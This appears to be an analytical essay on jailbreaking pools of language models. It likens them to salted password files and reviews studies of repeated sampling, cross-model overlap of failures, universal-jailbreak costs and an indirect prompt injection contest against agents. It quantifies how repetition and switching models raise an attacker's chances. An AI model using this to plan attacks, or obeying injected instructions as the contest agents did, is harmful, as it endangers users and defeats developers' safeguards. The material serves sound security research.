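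The paper describes the aim in medical terms: "We can't prevent the occasional illness, but we can prevent an epidemic." Later researchers have kept the definition. Farshim and Tessaro, in *Password Hashing and Preprocessing* (2021), extended the analysis to attackers who have done unlimited preparatory work on the hash function. *Multi-Instance Unrecoverability of iMHF-Based Password Hashing* calls the definition the widely accepted model for secrets that are easy to guess or correlated.

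A person who needs a harmful answer from any one model is like the multi-user attacker, who wins with a single break. The theorem about salts offers no protection against a password thief who needs only one password. It bounds the number of trials per success, but the first success can still take few trials if one password is weak.

### A pool of models as a salted file

A pool of language models resembles a salted password file in that one model's answer to a query gives no direct information about how another would answer. The comparison fails where models share weaknesses. Random salts guarantee that a hash computed for one account is useless against another, but models have no such guarantee, and those trained on similar data with similar methods may be vulnerable to the same inputs. An attacker who has broken one model may then have a better than usual chance of breaking the next.

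Targets can share a weakness that salts wouldn't remove. Morris and Thompson describe a computer installation that gave its users random passwords of eight letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years, but the program that generated the passwords had very few possible starting values. In about a minute, a friendly attacker tried every password the program could produce and found all of the ones in use. With salts, the attacker would have had to repeat the search for each account but would still have found every password. Transfer between models is similar in that it makes each query more likely to succeed, but the attacker must still query each model separately.

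Bellare and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because one person often uses related passwords on several accounts. Their framework covers correlated passwords, but their formula for guessing difficulty assumes independence. Without it, the whole file's security still depends on how hard the set of passwords is to guess, but there is no simple way to calculate that difficulty.

### Common passwords

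A cipher's secret keys are all equally likely, so no guess is better than another, but some passwords are much more common than others. Bonneau studied the passwords of 69.3 million Yahoo users. A Yahoo server hashed each password with a secret value and destroyed that value before researchers received the data, so he could count repeated passwords without learning what they were. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users. His figures imply that an attacker with ten guesses per account would open about 1.8% of accounts, so the last nine guesses together would open fewer accounts than the first.

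An attacker with many accounts to choose from has a large advantage that salts do not remove. Bonneau calls a large number of accounts "an important resource for a real attacker". By his estimates, an attacker who knew exactly how popular every password was would need about two million guesses for an even chance of opening one particular account. An attacker willing to open any account would have an even chance after trying the most common password on 64 of them. The second attacker needs about 33,000 times fewer trials, although each trial tests only one account, because he moves to a new account when the most common password fails instead of trying less likely ones on the same account.

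The speedup from attacking a pool of accounts soon stops growing, unlike the speedup in key search. Once the pool contains a few hundred accounts, it very probably includes someone with the most common password, and adding more accounts doesn't reduce the work needed for the first success. Whether models offer a similar advantage depends partly on how quickly repeated attempts on one model become less useful. Retrying a wrong password on the same account is useless, but a model that has refused an input may answer it on another run.

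Common passwords also weaken the guarantee that the theorem about salts provides. When some passwords are more common than others, Bellare and colleagues replace the size of the dictionary with a number that depends only on the most common password. With Bonneau's figure of 1.08% for that password, the guarantee is only as strong as if every user had picked at random from 93 passwords. Breaking every account would take far more work than the guarantee implies, because many users choose rare passwords, which the formula doesn't account for.

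Users with nothing obvious in common can still choose the same passwords. In Bonneau's data, the most popular password accounted for at least 0.14% of users in every group he examined. When he simulated attacks with 1,000 guesses per account, using a list based on speakers of the wrong language reduced the number of successes by at most a factor of 4.8. An organisation with many staff is therefore likely to have at least one weak account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Protect Your Organization Against Password Spraying* cites 2017 research by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that 75% of organisations had an account with one of the 1,000 most common passwords.

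### Rate limits and blocklists

An attacker without a copy of the file has to guess through the login page, where the website can count failures. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standard *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), requires the website to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. NIST chose the number to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring access for legitimate users. The UK government's *Password Guidance* of 2015 recommended a limit of around ten.

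A limit on guesses per account does little to stop an attacker who will accept any account. If 1% of users chose the same password, trying it once on each of 1,000 accounts opens about ten of them, and no account records more than one failure. Tightening the limit barely helps, because the first few guesses open most of the accounts the attacker will get. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) estimates, from passwords used on the website Neopets, that reducing the limit from 128 guesses to 64 would protect only about an additional 0.5% of accounts.

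Official guidance therefore combines rate limits with blocklists. The US standard requires websites to check each new password against a list of common, expected and previously stolen passwords, and to reject any match. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that the list is meant to block very common passwords that an attacker might guess before the rate limit takes effect, so an enormous list adds little.

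The two measures depend on each other. Suppose a blocklist left no password in use by more than one person in a million. Each guess would have at most a one-in-a-million chance, so an attacker who made 100 guesses on each of 1,000 accounts would open at most 0.1 accounts on average. With a million accounts, that maximum would rise to 100, because each additional account allows another 100 guesses. Real blocklists fall short of this. NIST notes that people respond to password rules predictably, for example by changing "password" to "Password1", and its standard requires websites to help users choose a better password after a rejection.

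Blocklists also help against a stolen file, but the rate limit no longer applies. NIST notes that a stolen file particularly attracts attackers who want any user's password rather than a specific one. Besides salts and slow hashing, NIST recommends another hashing or encryption step with a secret key that the website stores separately. Without that key, a thief can't practically guess passwords, so this step protects the first account as well as the rest.

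A website can apply all of these measures to every account it holds, whereas the models in a pool belong to different companies. Each company can monitor use of its own hosted models and fix their weaknesses, but it can't do the same for a competitor's.

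## Asking one model the same thing many times

A model that has refused a request may answer it on another attempt, so a person who wants a harmful answer can gain just by asking the same model again. The benefit of a pool is only what it adds beyond repeated attempts on one model.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how effective repetition alone is at getting harmful replies. The study sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. It collected 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million replies per model. An automatic judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, the study also collected one reply to each request at temperature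 zero.

The table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40-fold |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27-fold |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60-fold |

Llama-3.1-8B answered about five of the requests when each was asked once and about 230 when each was asked ten thousand times. Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, went from answering one request to answering 56. The change in temperature may account for some of the increase.

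The order of the models also depends on the number of attempts. In a smaller test with 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply to 17% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 11%. Llama becomes the weaker of the two somewhere beyond 1,000 replies. Pool gain is relative to the weakest model, so a figure calculated from one reply per request may not hold for an attacker who asks a thousand times.

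### False alarms add up too

Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 as harmful. If a model refuses all 10,000 attempts at each request, the judge will still flag at least one refusal for about 63% of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, a judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while a language model that graded whether replies were specific and convincing counted successes on 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

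The tail-risk figures come from the more careful kind of judge, and its false alarms can be roughly checked against the table. The judge flagged replies to at most 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't have affected more than that. If false alarms also affected 17.9% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, at random, about 68% of requests would still have drawn a harmful reply. The two models write different refusals, so the error rates could differ, but the judge would have to be far less accurate on Llama's replies for false alarms to explain most of the 74% of requests flagged for that model.

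### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Collecting 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, but a smaller test usually misses rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The tail-risk study avoids this problem by using importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

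The researchers first make an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. They sample replies from the copy and give each reply a weight, which is the probability of that exact text under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They then add up the weights of the harmful replies and divide by the total number of replies to estimate how often the original model gives a harmful reply.

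Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so half the time. Harmful replies are then 5,000 times as common in the copy, so their weights average 1/5,000. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 250 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 250/5,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original's actual rate.

The technique fails if the copy is too unlike the original. Most weights are then close to zero, a few are enormous, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of the enormous ones. The researchers searched for a copy that stayed close to the original but still produced enough harmful replies. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Building the copy requires the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use this method on a hosted model. Ordinary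 sampling can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The experiments didn't cover long conversations or models that reason before answering.

Such small probabilities matter to developers because their models have many users. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one harmful reply a day on average. Some queries are also riskier than others, and a developer who expects a million of them must allow for the riskiest one in a million, which a test set of a few thousand probably doesn't contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates that risk by extrapolating from the ten riskiest requests in the test set. The tail-risk researchers tried a related forecast on 7,725 reworded requests and found that estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the worst cases among the rest.

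### What a short test can miss

If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, one refusal rules out only values of p above 0.95 at the usual 95% confidence level. Five refusals in a row rule out values above 0.45, and 10,000 in a row rule out values above 0.0003.

A short test is enough to show how a model usually responds to a request. Larsen found that one reply from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1, and recommended up to ten replies per request for a reliable verdict. But a test that short can miss the unusual response an attacker is waiting for. A request with p = 0.001 would produce no harmful answer in ten replies 99% of the time.

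Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, separate the two purposes. They ran 5,694 requests through two small models, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of Qwen 2.5 7B's replies that the judge rated unsafe barely moved, from 7.50% to 7.54%. The number of requests with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B the share of unsafe replies stayed at 0.63% while the number of requests more than tripled, from 84 to 290. Five replies therefore measured the average failure rate well and missed at least half of the requests on which each model could fail. (When one of the researchers graded 200 replies by hand, about a fifth of those the judge had called failures turned out not to be.)

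There is disagreement about how many replies a test needs. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the rise in observed failures comes between small and moderate numbers of replies, and concludes that moderate testing often reveals most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. This looks too optimistic for Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of requests with at least one harmful reply was 11% after 100 replies and 74% after 10,000. The conclusion may still be accurate for what ordinary users will encounter.

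### Why the hardest requests dominate

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the request is still unanswered after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But earlier researchers found that the unanswered share of a whole test set falls only as a power of k, which is much slower.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the two in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. (The attempts varied the input instead of repeating it exactly, but the arithmetic requires only that attempts on a request be independent and equally likely to succeed.) Each request followed the exponential rule on its own, but for most of the models the average across requests followed a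 power law, because some requests had a very small p.

After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have been answered. The requests that remain mostly have a p of around 1/k or less, so the unanswered share depends on how many requests are that hard. Write f(p) for the density of requests with success chance p. The unanswered share is then

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

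Suppose that near p = 0 the density behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Changing the variable from p to z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

U(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the reverse: under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

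The exponent b describes how common very hard requests are. If every value of p is equally common, b is 1 and the unanswered share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many requests unanswered. If b is 1/2, very hard requests are more common, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts.

There is no power law without enough very hard requests. Llama 3 8B eventually answered all 159 requests, and its unanswered share fell faster than a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a general result that the decline is faster than every power law if the density of p near zero is at most a constant times exp(−c/p^α), for some positive c and α. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean power law, because the measured exponent keeps rising as attempts increase.

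Even where a power law holds, a short test can give the wrong exponent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that such laws usually apply only when k is large, and that a different term can dominate when k is small. They had more success estimating the distribution of p directly and extrapolating from that. They also recommend spending more of the test budget on requests that rarely succeed, because those determine the results after thousands of attempts.

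Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that difficulty is spread out partly because people who build test sets avoid making every request too easy or too hard, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that form a neat curve. The exponent may therefore depend as much on the test set as on the model. A person with one particular request faces a single value of p, and usually doesn't know it.

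### A worked example, and the contrast with keys

Suppose a third of the requests in a set have a 0.1 chance of success per attempt, a third have a 0.01 chance, and a third have a 0.001 chance. The table shows the share of requests answered after a given number of attempts.

| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
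| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |

The average chance per attempt is 3.7%. If every request had exactly that chance, 100 attempts would answer 98% of them instead of 58%, and the average wait for an answer would be 27 attempts. With the unequal thirds, the average wait is 370 attempts, and the hardest third accounts for most of it. (Three fixed values don't produce a true power law. After a few thousand attempts only the hardest third is left, and the unanswered share then falls exponentially.)

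Key search has no counterpart to the hard third. If each guess has the same chance q of matching some key in the pool, the chance of success within k guesses lies between kq·e^(−kq) and kq, according to bounds derived in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). When kq is 0.1, the chance is between 9% and 10%. It grows almost in proportion to the number of guesses until success becomes likely, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many guesses. In the example, raising the share of requests answered from 10% to 90% takes about 400 times as many attempts, from 3 to roughly 1,200.

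A refusal is also evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, whereas an attacker who guesses keys at random learns nothing from a miss about how hard the next guess will be. If someone picks a request from the example without knowing its p, the first attempt has a 3.7% chance of success, but after 100 refusals the next attempt has about a 0.36% chance.

### More attempts or more models

Whether switching to a second model helps after repeated refusals depends on why the first model kept refusing. If a request that is hard for one model is equally hard for every other, a reply from a second model is no more likely to succeed than another reply from the first, so adding models is the same as adding attempts. But if different requests are hard for different models, 100 refusals from one model are only weak evidence that the next will refuse, and the request gets a fresh chance there.

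In the idealised pool, every query had the same chance of success, and spreading queries over M models gained nothing. When difficulty varies from model to model, a pool can reduce the number of queries needed for a first success, even though each query still reaches only one model. This reduction has a limit that doesn't depend on M. In the example, the first query to a new model has the highest chance of success, 3.7%, so the average number of queries needed can't fall below 27 however many models there are. That is about a fourteenth of the 370 needed with one model. In key search, by contrast, each doubling of the pool continues to halve the work.

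The experiments on single models give weak, mixed evidence on whether difficulty is shared between models. Broadwater and Broadwater could partly predict from a request's content whether it would fail after passing the five-reply test. The tenth of requests they ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. A request's content is the same for every model, so this suggests that some difficulty is shared. But long requests had more hidden failures than average in Gemma and fewer in Qwen.

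Difficulty also depends on small changes in wording. The tail-risk researchers had another language model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning or trying to evade refusal. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% when each was replaced by its riskiest rewording. If a change that a reader would hardly notice can matter that much to one model, two separately trained models could easily respond differently to the same wording. Testing this requires giving them the same prompts and comparing the results.

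## Commercial models given the same harmful requests

Trying a second model after the first has refused helps an attacker more when the two models fail on different requests. Two recent studies sent several commercial models the same harmful requests. Neither reported how many requests broke at least one model, but their other counts put limits on that number.

### Three models and 480 prompts

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, sent 480 prompts to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, leading models at the time, since replaced by newer ones. The prompts were eight versions each of 60 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud, exam cheating, violence and election interference in Nigeria. Each model replied once to each prompt. An automatic judge, which agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample, marked 933 of the 1,440 replies as unsafe.

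| | Prompts | Share of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro failed | 352 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1 failed | 297 | 61.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus failed | 284 | 59.2% |
| All three failed | 200 | 41.7% |

About 200 prompts (41.7%) broke all three models. If the models had failed independently, the share would have been the product of their failure rates, 26.8%, or about 129 prompts. Only the excess of 71 prompts needs explaining, because models that fail this often will fail together on many prompts by chance. Said and Sani, however, take the whole 41.7% as a sign of gaps in safety training that all three developers share.

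The way the prompts were written explains some of the extra joint failures. The models' average failure rate ranged from 39% on one of the eight versions to 87% on another. Assuming that models fail independently within each version, rather than across the whole set, gives about 150 joint failures, which accounts for about 20 of the extra 71. The other 50 or so probably come from differences between the requests themselves, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, among small models, some prompts break every model nearly every time and others almost never break any.

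### From joint failures to the union rate

Said and Sani write that 64.8% of attempts drew harmful content from at least one model. That figure is 933 divided by 1,440, which is the average of the three models' failure rates. The share of prompts on which at least one model failed must be at least 73.3%, because Gemini 3 Pro alone failed on that many.

The counts put the pool gain between 1.04 and 1.36. The 200 prompts that broke all three models account for 600 of the 933 unsafe replies. The other 333 fall on the remaining 280 prompts, each of which drew at most two. If as many as possible fell two to a prompt, they would cover only 167 prompts, and 367 prompts (76.5%) would have broken at least one model. This pairing is possible because no one model produced more than half of the 333. If the replies overlapped as little as possible, they would cover all 280, and every prompt in the set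 would have broken at least one model. The paper also gives each model's failures version by version, but those counts don't narrow the range.

| Pattern of failures | Prompts that break at least one model | Union rate | Pool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as the counts allow | 367 | 76.5% | 1.04 |
| Some prompts break every model, the rest break models independently | 431 | 90% | 1.22 |
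| Independent on all prompts | 460 | 95.8% | 1.31 |
| As little overlap as the counts allow | 480 | 100% | 1.36 |

The table includes full independence only for comparison, since it would have produced 129 joint failures instead of 200. In the pattern above it, which does fit the count of 200, about 174 prompts break any model and the three models fail independently on the other 306. If the set also contains prompts that no model answers, the union rate would be below 90%.

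At the top of the range, the union rate would be above the chance figure, even though the models failed together more often than chance predicts. Both are possible because the joint failure rate counts only the prompts that broke all three models. On the other 280 prompts, the models' failures could in principle have barely overlapped. A high joint failure rate alone is therefore weak evidence that extra models add little.

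The pool gain could not have exceeded 1.36, because Gemini 3 Pro left only 128 prompts unanswered. The other two models answered at least 15 of those and possibly all of them. The ceiling was even lower in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025), which tested ten models on 100 harmful requests. Two models complied with all 100, so the pool gain was exactly 1. Of the 100 requests, 79 succeeded against eight or more models and 19 against all ten.

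These figures also don't separate the benefit of more models from the benefit of more attempts. Asking all three models takes 1,440 queries, enough to try each prompt three times on Gemini 3 Pro alone. That would probably have turned some of the 128 refusals into answers too, but how many is unknown because each model replied only once to each prompt.

### Three Anthropic models under automated attack

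*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports much lower failure rates, which leave far more room for a pool to help. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, began with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A separate language model without the usual refusals wrote the prompts, and a panel of judge models decided whether each apparent success was actually harmful.

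A later round of the study added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Each of the three models received two attacks per request, one that revised its prompts in response to the target's replies and one that did not, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

| Model | Successful attempts | Share of 15,652 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 426 | 2.72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 902 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 8.19% |

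The percentages are shares of attempts and not of requests. A request that fell to both kinds of attack counts twice, so the share of requests on which Fable 5.1 failed at least once could be anywhere from 8.8% to 16.4%. For the union rate it is simplest to treat each pairing of a request with a kind of attack as a separate item. The union then depends on how the models' failures overlap:

| Pattern of failures | Union rate | Joint failure rate | Pool gain |
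|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: each model fails only where every weaker one also fails | 8.2% | 2.7% | 1 |
| Independent | 15.8% | 0.01% | 1.93 |
| Disjoint: no two models ever fail on the same item | 16.7% | 0% | 2.04 |

The share of items that break at least one model is nearly the same whether failures are independent or disjoint, because failures this rare seldom coincide by chance. If the three models failed independently, only about two items in 15,652 would break all of them. At Said and Sani's higher failure rates, a quarter of the prompts would break all three models by chance.

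### What the categories reveal

The study concludes that the three models fail in largely different places. In cybersecurity, for example, one model failed on 9.2% of attempts and the other two on 0.3% and 1.2%. Some differences may come from safeguards outside the models. Anthropic runs Fable 5 alongside separate classifiers, AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

However, the models' different weak categories don't show how often they fail on the same requests. Two models that each fail on 5% of the requests in a category could fail on exactly the same ones or on entirely different ones. The study reports failures by category and by kind of attack, but not which requests more than one model failed on.

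The category counts rule out nested failures. Within each category and kind of attack, the union includes at least as many items as broke the model that did worst there. Adding up those largest counts over the ten categories and two kinds of attack gives 1,518 items, or 9.7%. The pool gain is therefore at least 1.18 and could be as high as 2.04, depending on how much the models' failures overlap, which nobody has published. If the models failed independently within each category, the union rate would be 15.7%, close to the 15.8% calculated without categories.

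That overlap probably exceeds chance, because it did in Said and Sani's test and because the three models come from a single developer. A union rate somewhat below 15.7% seems the best guess, though the evidence is indirect.

A joint failure would also mean something different here. Said and Sani sent every model the same text, while the attacking model in this study could write a different prompt for each target. If two models fail on the same request, each can be made to answer it, but possibly only with different prompts, so these results don't show whether a prompt that works on one model transfers to another.

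### A change of attacker between rounds

An open model wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the first round, and a newer one wrote those for Fable 5.1 in the second. If the newer attacker was better, it would have raised Fable 5.1's failure rate even if the target models were equally resistant. The study gives reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. For example, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, which a stronger attacker should not cause. Testing Fable 5 against the newer attacker would have settled the question, but the study did not do this.

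An inflated rate for the weakest model would make the pool gain look too small. Suppose Fable 5.1 had failed on only 5.76% of attempts against the older attacker, the same rate as Opus 4.8. The independent union rate would then fall from 15.8% to 13.6%, but the pool gain would rise from 1.93 to 2.36, because the three models would be closer to equally hard to jailbreak. The measured rates also depend on the judges. Franco first reported success rates of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5 for the more effective attack, and a stricter panel later reduced them to 8.5% and 5.0%.

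The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76% and Fable 5 on 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive attack succeeded 10% to 12% of the time against each model. Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came largely from not replying. This is useful to developers, but the unadjusted rates are the right measure of an attacker's work, because an attempt that gets an empty reply still uses a query.

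### The limit on successes per query

To bring the number of queries into the comparison, suppose an attacker has N requests and sends each of them once to all M models, for a total of MN queries. Let f₁, f₂, …, f_M be the models' failure rates and U the number of requests that at least one model answers. By the union bound, U can't exceed the sum of the models' separate totals:

U ≤ N(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

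Dividing both sides by the number of queries gives

U / MN ≤ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M) / M.

The right-hand side is the average failure rate, which can't exceed the weakest model's failure rate. An attacker who sends every request to every model therefore gets no more answered requests per query than the weakest model would give alone. The two yields are equal only if all the models have the same failure rate and no two fail on the same request.

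With a pool gain of g, the attacker gets answers to g times as many requests but sends M times as many queries, so the success rate per query is g/M times the weakest model's rate. For the three Anthropic models, the limit is 5.6% per attempt, compared with 8.2% for Fable 5.1 alone.

In Said and Sani's test the average is 64.8%, which they mistook for the union rate. The number of prompts sets a tighter limit, because 1,440 queries can't yield more than 480 answered prompts, or 33% per query. That is less than half the rate for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

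Key search has no such limit, because with shared trials the left-hand side of the inequality would be U/N instead of U/MN, and that factor of M is the speedup.

### Stopping at the first answer

Once one model answers, an attacker has no reason to send the same request to the others. Stopping there saves queries and loosens the limit.

Suppose two models each answer five of ten requests, with no overlap. Sending all ten requests to both models yields ten answers in 20 queries, or 50% per query. If the attacker stops sending a request once a model answers it, the first model receives all ten requests and answers five, and the second receives only the five refused requests and answers them all. That yields ten answers in 15 queries, or 67%, compared with 50% for either model alone.

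If the models fail independently, the attacker's overall success rate can't exceed the rate against the weakest model. A refusal from one model is then no evidence about another, so every query to a given model succeeds at that model's usual rate, and the overall rate is a weighted average of those rates. If failures overlap more than chance predicts, the requests left over after a refusal are harder than average, and the next model fails on them less often than usual. The attacker can beat the weakest model's rate only if the models tend to fail on different requests.

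Even then the saving is small unless failures are common. If M models each fail on a share f of the requests and never on the same ones, stopping early raises successes per query from f to

f / (1 − (M − 1)f/2).

For three models with a failure rate of 5%, the increase is from 5% to 5.3%. With a failure rate of 30%, it is from 30% to 43%, because many requests get an answer from an earlier model and never reach the later ones.

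One study falls on each side of this distinction. The table gives the highest success rates consistent with their published counts, whatever order the attacker uses.

| | Weakest model alone | Every request to every model | Stopping at the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, per query | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, per attempt | 8.2% | 5.6% | 6.0% |

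Stopping early more than doubles the limit in the first row. The new limit is only slightly higher than the rate for Gemini 3 Pro alone, and reaching it would require the least possible overlap. In the second row, more than nine in ten attempts fail against every model, so stopping early rarely saves anything.

An attempt in the second row can also contain many queries. Franco found that successful attacks usually succeeded within one or two rounds of revision, while unsuccessful ones could continue until they used up their allowance. There must therefore be fewer successes per query than per attempt.

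These rates are averages over a list of requests, so they are relevant to an attacker who wants many answers or doesn't mind which request succeeds. But if an attacker has one particular request and the weakest model refuses it every time, a model with a lower average rate may still answer. The pool can then reduce the queries needed for a first success, as in the earlier example where each model is hard to jailbreak on different requests.

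### Looking for one attack that works broadly

A third test bears more directly on first successes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading commercial models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against one model, 18 against another and none against the other two.

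A trial is one jailbreak tested on one model. Against the weakest model, 63 in 1,000 trials succeed, so an attacker choosing jailbreaks at random needs about 16 trials on average for the first success. The average success rate across the four models is 2%. If the attacker tests every jailbreak on all four, between 63 and 81 work on at least one model, depending on how many of the 18 that work on the other models are also among the 63. The first success then takes 12 to 16 jailbreaks on average, or 49 to 63 trials, since each jailbreak is tested four times. That is three to four times as many trials as searching on the weakest model alone.

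If one trial could check a jailbreak against all four models, the extra work would disappear, but the expected number of trials would fall only from 16 to 12 at best, because three of the four models contribute so few successes. With four equally hard keys, it would fall to about a quarter.

The same research group, the nonprofit FAR.AI, also expresses these results in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs an average of $58 for the weakest model, $278 for the next, and more than $14,000 for each of the two strongest, if one exists for them at all. At those rates, an attacker who divided the money equally among the four models could expect to spend about $190 before the first success. The estimates assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's own software and searches at random. In a separate set of 500 jailbreaks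 assembled with expert guidance, 385 worked broadly on the weakest model and 231 on the next.

FAR.AI argues that malicious users will try other models when one refuses, so the safety of the whole group depends heavily on its weakest members. The costs support this, since making the weakest model as strong as the two strongest would raise the lowest price from $58 to $278, while strengthening only the other three would leave it at $58.

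## Thirteen models attacked in one competition

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks that break one model also break others, which failure rates alone don't show. They took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on many others. Attacks that worked on the most resistant model usually worked on other models, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on it.

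### The competition

The attacks came from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with help from several AI developers and from British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

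The contestants tried to make models take harmful actions rather than write harmful text. In each of 41 scenarios, the model was running an agent, a program that reads material and takes actions for a user, such as sorting email or editing code. The contestant controlled one piece of what the agent read and hid instructions in it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

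The rules favoured the attackers. Contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single hidden message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

### How far hidden instructions resemble jailbreaks

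In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user. When the attack is a hidden instruction, the attacker is someone else and the user has done nothing wrong, as Dziemian (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Many of the harmful actions in the contest also looked ordinary, such as marking an urgent email as read. A model that is very good at refusing dangerous requests could still take such actions, because the harm lies in whose instruction it is following.

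The two kinds of attack can have very different success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that allowed both, with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Contestants succeeded 5.7% of the time when they wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in its data. For prohibited content, the category closest to jailbreaking, the rates were 4.8% and 15.9%. Success rates from the 2026 contest are therefore a poor estimate of how often a jailbreak would work on the same models.

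The pattern of transfer is probably a better guide. The earlier contest included many direct attacks, and attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on that contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

Transfer between models is more useful to an attacker who hides instructions than to one who wants a harmful answer. Agents running on many different models may read the same web page, so a single hidden instruction, unlike a jailbreak, can be tried against all of those models at once.

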